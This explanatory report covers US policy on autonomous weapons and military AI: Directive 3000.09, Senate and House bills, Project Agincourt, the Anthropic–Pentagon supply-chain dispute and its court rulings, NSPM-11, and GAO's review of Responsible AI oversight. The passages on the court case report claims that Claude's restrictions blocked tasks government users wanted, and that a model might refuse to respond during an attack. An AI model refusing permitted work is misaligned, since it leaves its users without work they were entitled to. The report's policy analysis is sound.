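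A weapon much like this one has already killed civilians. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched a drone with no radio link towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which drew on a New York Times investigation. The drone's software chose the target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. Autonomy may not have caused the deaths, since a missile steered by a person can also miss. But the first American review would have had to consider the danger to bystanders from a weapon that targets propane tanks in a city.

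### What the 2023 revision changed

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly because officials added the AI ethics principles, a flow chart and the working group. They also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 definition, quoted by FAS at the time, referred to a "human operator". The new definition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

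Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the revision was meant to clear up two opposite misunderstandings of the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although it restricted neither their development nor their use. Some Pentagon leaders treated the directive's review process as a barrier to building such weapons at all. Kahn also thinks the revision handles upgrades better, because it explicitly requires a review when a service adds autonomous functions to a weapon already in use.

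Human Rights Watch's main objections apply to both versions of the directive. It wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" and regards judgement as a weaker standard, since someone can exercise judgement before launch and have no control afterwards. It also objects that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy. The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it would not cover a weapon that the CIA operated. Kahn argues that proposals for an outright ban tend to miss the differences between technologies and so leave loopholes for states that want the weapons.

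Nobody outside the government can tell how well the reviews work. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through one, and Kahn found no sign of a change by March 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused that autumn to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The directive may have discouraged the services from proposing such weapons, or the services may have found that semi-autonomous ones met their needs.

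### Has the Pentagon issued a new version?

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum doesn't mention human judgement, the senior reviews or the waiver, so Hegseth is free to keep, tighten or drop each of them.

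No new version of the 2023 directive appears to be public as of early December. In late October, Hindustan Times mentioned only the order to write one, and in November *'A moral red line'*, by Rabechault and Zamora, still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard. The Pentagon may have finished a version but not released it. It may also be late, because its usual review of a new directive takes about 160 working days and would have run into January 2027 even if a draft had been ready when Trump signed the order.

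Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less concerned about the update because he expects the military to insist on weapons that work. Commanders do have a strong interest in reliability, but in January Hegseth listed testing among the barriers to remove, so some leaders may give reliability less weight.

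The clearest sign of where policy may go is the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Such doctrine describes what planners expect and does not approve any weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

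Outside accounts don't settle whether that is true of every weapon. Just Security found no reports of the United States fielding offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement that it had not. Rabechault and Zamora write that analysts have noted the use of such weapons in US attacks on Iran, but name no weapon or analyst.

### Proposals for clearer definitions

Just Security says the Pentagon should explain how closely an operator must define a "specific target group". In its example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or choosing targets themselves. That distinction determines whether the swarm needed a senior review.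 The directive could settle much of this by limiting how far and how long a weapon may search after its targets split up.

A second problem is that software can often do more than the military lets it do. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike. If only a setting or a standing order keeps such a drone semi-autonomous, a unit could make it autonomous in minutes. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without approval. That rule depends on commanders obeying it under pressure, perhaps when jamming has cut the radio link and they can only strike autonomously or not at all.

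CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, arguing that the software that assigns targets to many drones can be the real weapon. It would extend the definition to any "agent" capable of selecting and engaging targets alone, whether it runs inside a munition or in a command post. This would close a gap, since a network could select targets and pass them to simple drones that appear to be following an operator's orders. But the paper also suggests covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The narrower version is more practical, because the broader one could bring in navigation aids and intelligence databases, leaving reviewers with hundreds of systems to approve and little time for the most dangerous ones.

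The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons scheduled a meeting in Geneva for 16 to 20 November to discuss whether to negotiate binding rules. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing a treaty that banned drones that choose their own targets but allowed those that follow a person's choice, because both kinds can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell which kind of drone they had only because its computer was unencrypted.

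### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has used three consecutive annual defence bills to find out how the Pentagon applies the directive. The fiscal 2024 bill required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. If Hegseth has already issued an unpublished version, those committees should know about it.

The fiscal 2025 bill required yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 bill then required written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also required the yearly reports to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National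 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

These laws let members of Congress ask informed questions but don't let anyone block a weapon. The committees may not hear of a waiver until a month after it is issued, when the weapon may already be in combat. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than first estimated, and that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the yearly reports. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on open-ended waivers.

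The Pentagon may also be able to avoid reporting some waivers under section 1061. The Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth ordered in January can waive department policies such as the directive, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon would treat a decision by the board as a waiver it has to report.

### The Senate's plan to put the rules into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also used large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Interest in the issue had grown after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its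 models in fully autonomous weapons.

The bill would make the existing reviews a legal requirement. Weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to interrupt or end an attack, and fail-safes that return control to a person. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help investigators after a mistaken strike, when it can be hard to tell whether the software, the data or the operator was at fault. A central register would list failures and near misses.

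The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added "ultimate human responsibility", but defined neither in a way that sets a minimum. The list of features helps, since a person who can't see or stop a weapon can hardly supervise it. But the bill would not settle how much a commander must know about a target before launch, or how long a weapon may search on its own. Responsibility also differs from control, because a law can hold a commander responsible for a strike that he or she had no means of foreseeing.

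The bill still allows autonomous weapons, and Liang finds that it largely endorses them. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) therefore overstates the measure's effect when it describes it as blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told the same outlet that putting the directive into law is necessary but not sufficient. He fears that without more specific rules, human oversight could become "ceremonial".

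Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Senate text does not directly address the urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Enforcement could be weak too, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

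Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who is responsible for some of the bill's AI provisions, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The Senate's limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It allows the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who also pressed for the AGI committee, warned that any policy in this field could be out of date within six months. That is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against a basic rule on human decisions, which doesn't depend on which AI model is used. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a detailed law expires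 after a year or two unless Congress renews it.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous weapons faster. In April Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. By 30 September the plan had grown into Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Owen West took leave from the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the project. He and his deputy, Max Strasiser, both report to Hegseth.

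| Element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Exists; coordinates investment and advises on priorities |
| Project Agincourt | Exists; writes the plan for the command |
| The command itself | Planned to start work by 1 October 2027 |
| Its commander | Pentagon plans to send Trump a name by 7 January; the Senate must confirm |
| Its own budget and buying powers | Probably need legislation |

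*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created the portfolio manager's post by memo in the summer. The office is small, and the armed services will keep most of the money and contracts, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army has already issued its own plan, which includes fielding autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal 2028.

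Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Autonomous Warfare Command needs a new law. National Law Review instead cites an existing statute that lets the President create a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The statute makes National Law Review's account more convincing for the command itself. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may still need a new law, since they resemble those that Congress gave to Special Operations Command.

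Support in Congress is uncertain. The Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line but narrower buying powers. In December the head of the House Armed Services Committee signalled doubts about the effort, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser wrote in a memo of 30 November that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

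Project Agincourt will test the directive's reviews because West and Strasiser plan to put engineers and soldiers together and use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. "These new systems will not be declared ready on paper," they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Trials with real units are likely to expose faults that a laboratory would miss. Under the 2023 directive, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so the project can run them before the second review. Operational use does count, even for a prototype, so an autonomous weapon still in trials would need a review, an exemption or a waiver before it could be used in combat.

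### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no public evidence suggests that the Pentagon plans to hand that decision to a machine. But written policy offers less protection than it did, because Trump rescinded the Biden-era ban with NSM-25 and no public order appears to have replaced it. Directive 3000.09 contains no separate rule for nuclear weapons.

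The remaining statutory provision is a statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 defence act, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision on nuclear weapons. A later President can't revoke the statement by memorandum, but it is worded as a principle and has no penalty or enforcement procedure.

The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Its ban would also be narrower than Biden's, which covered the steps that inform a President's decision. Under the Senate text, an AI system could still be used to warn the President of incoming enemy missiles.

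## Can an AI company limit how the military uses its models?

An AI company can refuse to work with the Pentagon or ask for limits on what the military does with its models. If it insists on limits that the Pentagon rejects, though, it may lose the contract and also be excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic in this way after a dispute over two such limits. A month earlier, a judge in California had struck down a parallel exclusion as illegal punishment for the company's public criticism.

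### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

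Claude Gov, the government's version of Claude, had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. By January 2026 the policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off. The Pentagon does not seem to have considered the limits a danger at first, since its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while they were in force.

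The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

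In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. They reportedly used Claude in the operation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article citing Al Jazeera. Claude's role is unclear. An Anthropic executive then asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Maduro.

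Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company. Lin found little to support this reasoning. The government's file doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had also told it that the company had no objection.

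Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. It is odd to threaten both, because the first would treat Claude as too dangerous to use even though the second would treat it as essential.

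Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The war with Iran began the following day, and Claude was reportedly still in use.

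### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations, each under a different law. For both, he had to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The government had normally kept such designations for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

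| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Annual defence bill for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
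| Where a company sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September |

The 2018 act has companies bring challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against government agencies. The older law names no court. Challenges to agencies ordinarily start in a district court, so Anthropic sued under that law in San Francisco, its home city. It filed both cases on 9 March. The California case also covered the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which went well beyond either law.

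### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked all of these measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company making this claim must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

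Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had written of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a four-page memo that was the government's entire written case, Michael argued that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He dated the memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why the Pentagon would be close to signing with a company that it thought might sabotage its systems.

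The government's technical case also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that a model does not change once deployed, that the company cannot access one inside a military system, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

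The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not open arguments about contract terms. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government admitted that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

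Lin stressed that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another. Lin's ruling therefore protects a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms and publicly explains why, but it does not entitle any company to a contract on its own terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas then wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

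The case depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word could only mean hostile acts, such as planting malicious code, because it appears in a list beginning with "sabotage". Katsas took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates its own product when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Lin had reasonably required a bad motive under section 3252, because that law refers to an "adversary".

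The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two of its reasons. Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The government's main example of blocked tasks in the California case is fairly weak, because it involved Centers for Disease Control and Prevention staff using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew.

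Katsas also accepted that no milder measure would be enough. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to checking each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had complained that the label branded it a threat, but Katsas answered that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much.

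The two courts disagree more seriously about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, noting that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept seeking a deal after Amodei published his views. Lin considered much the same history and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and might have quietly signed a deal afterwards. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the angriest language. But both designations came from the same officials in the same week, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

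Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because when a law lists particular acts and ends with a general phrase, courts often limit the phrase to acts of the same kind. Under that approach, a rule against "hitting, kicking or otherwise touching" an opponent would probably not forbid a handshake. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government brand any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

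Her warning is realistic. National Law Review notes that a software service's ability to cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk of "denying" access. All the leading AI developers train their models to decline some requests, so any of these companies could qualify. The Pentagon would still need evidence and a finding of necessity, but the majority was willing to accept the Secretary's judgement on both.

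### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every contractor, and that the Pentagon had bypassed the law's notice requirements. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered by early December.

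In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and full-court rehearings are rare. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own statements describe a different set of threats. This argument could help Anthropic if the full court looks beyond the statute's text.

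The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for unrelated business. It isn't always clear which uses are unrelated. For example, lawyers are unsure whether a contractor whose accounting software runs on Claude is using it to perform a contract. Some companies may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

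Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Adevărul reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The exclusion did not deter investors, though Lin's orders had blocked the broadest measures since March.

### Should the buyer or the seller set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that limits on military AI should come from the elected President and Congress, which decides what is lawful, rather than from an unelected executive such as Amodei. If each supplier added its own rules, a commander would have to keep track of what each model was allowed to do, and might lose a tool because a company's managers had changed their minds. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C.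 Circuit, against 15 for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier taking the work and keeping control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also argues that a restricted model could fail when troops need it. Military Times quoted Katsas as writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model that helps defend a ship might treat a swarm of incoming drones as autonomous warfare and refuse to respond. Michael told Lin's court that in December Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If his account is right, that arrangement would have been useless in a fast battle.

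But a contract term can't stop a model that is already running. Training can make any company's model refuse, and the Pentagon can look for such refusals before deployment. The danger of failure is therefore a better reason to test models thoroughly and have more than one supplier than to single out the company that stated its limits openly.

On weapons, Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The company trained the model and has studied how it fails, so it probably knows more about this than the buyer does. Engine makers set operating limits for similar reasons, and few people think this gives them a veto over the air force. The Pentagon could reply that it decides when a war justifies exceeding an engine's limits.

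The judges in the majority also worried about unreliable models. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this to support the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of a weapon that fires without a person's approval.

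Anthropic argues that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. No person could read records on millions of people, but a model could combine them into a profile of each one. Each purchase might be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. The argument describes the legal gap well, but a private contract is a poor way to fill it because the agency can switch to a supplier whose contract doesn't forbid this use.

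Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do. But the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, so the limit on autonomous weapons could soon have mattered.

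Michael has since described the company's terms more broadly, saying on television on 20 November that they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker reports. That does not match the court record. RedState reports that Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should decide how the military uses AI, but it could have exercised that authority by buying from another company. Its best reason for going further is that Claude could return in a subcontractor's product after the Pentagon ended its own agreement. Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

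### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and none had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The parts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

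OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons and the Pentagon is due to rewrite the directive. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when the two sides signed. If a court disagreed, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by changing its own policy.

OpenAI keeps some technical control because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software. Unlike a contract, this software can block a request as it arrives. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company. By Katsas's reasoning, OpenAI is also manipulating its product by using this software, but the Pentagon has not publicly objected.

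Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. Its agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose and discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The Pentagon and the other companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May have published little of the wording, so outsiders can't compare the agreements in detail.

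### How NSPM-11 makes the Pentagon's position general policy

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, applies much of the Pentagon's position to all agencies with a national security role. It doesn't name Anthropic. Its ban on vendor interference covers any company that "possesses the capability" to disable a system, alter it or prevent its use. Agencies may enforce the ban "through contractual clauses or other means".

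This clearly rules out a remote off switch and unapproved updates. Lin found that Anthropic could do neither with the models it supplied to the military. It is less clear whether a usage limit in a contract or a trained refusal counts as a "capability" to prevent use. An agency could reasonably decide that a refusal it knew about and accepted before deployment is not a problem. It could also follow Katsas and treat every refusal as a restriction that the company controls.

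The order to end contracts applies to companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" that goes against the memorandum. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). That is probably the intention, given the timing, but the wording is narrower. A company that declined one clause in one negotiation could argue that it had shown no pattern.

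Agencies may end a contract "for convenience", meaning for the government's own reasons, in which case they usually pay for work already done. They may also end it "for default", meaning they treat the company as having failed and may charge it the extra cost of a replacement. The order also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by selling its model through a larger contractor.

The memorandum's one-year waivers would let an agency keep a useful tool from a company it has otherwise dropped. They are meant for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity in April, while the Pentagon was defending the designations in court. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". A waiver could cover the NSA's kind of use, although no agency appears to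 have announced one.

Ending a contract under NSPM-11 is milder than a supply chain risk designation, because the agency doesn't have to call the company a security threat and other contractors can keep using its products. It is also easier to defend in court. Lin said that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, although an agency that ended a contract to punish criticism would still be open to a First Amendment challenge.

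The memorandum leaves AI companies little room to bargain, because every national security agency will probably make much the same demand. Congress has more power to set limits than any supplier does. The Pentagon asked to use models for any lawful purpose, so a law against a particular use would bind it no matter which company's model it bought.

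## Who checks the Pentagon's own use of AI?

Several groups check whether the Pentagon keeps to legal limits on military AI. A small staff under the CDAO promotes the department's ethics and safety rules, and an independent office oversees weapons tests. Inspectors general, lawyers and civil liberties officers examine particular systems or complaints, and Congress has its own auditors at GAO. Since 2025, the testing office has lost much of its staff, and most posts on the CDAO's team have been empty. Congress has ordered a new system for assessing AI models, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish the first assessments.

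### GAO's survey of ten projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021. GAO studied the department's guidance and records and surveyed officials in ten of its organisations about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

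GAO's sample covers only ten cases, while the department knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher. GAO cautions that the sample cannot show how common a problem is across the department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his "AI-first" strategy, although GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the answers.

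| Subject | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Project requirements | Four said that none matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

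The answer on requirements is probably the most serious. Requirements set out what a system must do, and officials normally write them before engineers build it. If the requirements don't include a way to audit the data, the contractor has no duty to supply one, and adding it later costs more. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, so officials may still change the requirements. The four teams also didn't break a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

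Monitoring matters because a system that passed its tests can perform worse later, for example when an enemy changes its camouflage. If an official doesn't know whether a project's system will be monitored, the project may have no money or staff for it.

The tenets ask officials to look for risks, so the six organisations that found some are less of a concern than they may seem. The four that found none could be a bigger worry, unless their systems are simple or far from use. Officials were also describing their own projects and had a reason to make them look good, so the problems they admitted are more believable than their reassurances.

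Some of the obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

### Three people for the whole department

A 2023 memo gave the CDAO ten posts for Responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the CDAO restructured after moving under the research and engineering chief.

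The team also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services share tools and settle differences over what the guidelines mean. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the staff were busy with guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials from four organisations said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done.

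By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. That total alone does not measure how much protection is missing, because the plan predates ChatGPT and some of the actions may be obsolete. Others may never happen, since Hegseth has told the CDAO to align older guidance with his strategy.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and address the team's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. NPR reported that it had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. A stronger reason to doubt that it will follow through is that CDAO officials had already told GAO they did not expect to hire. The department could still borrow or train people, because GAO did not insist on ten people.

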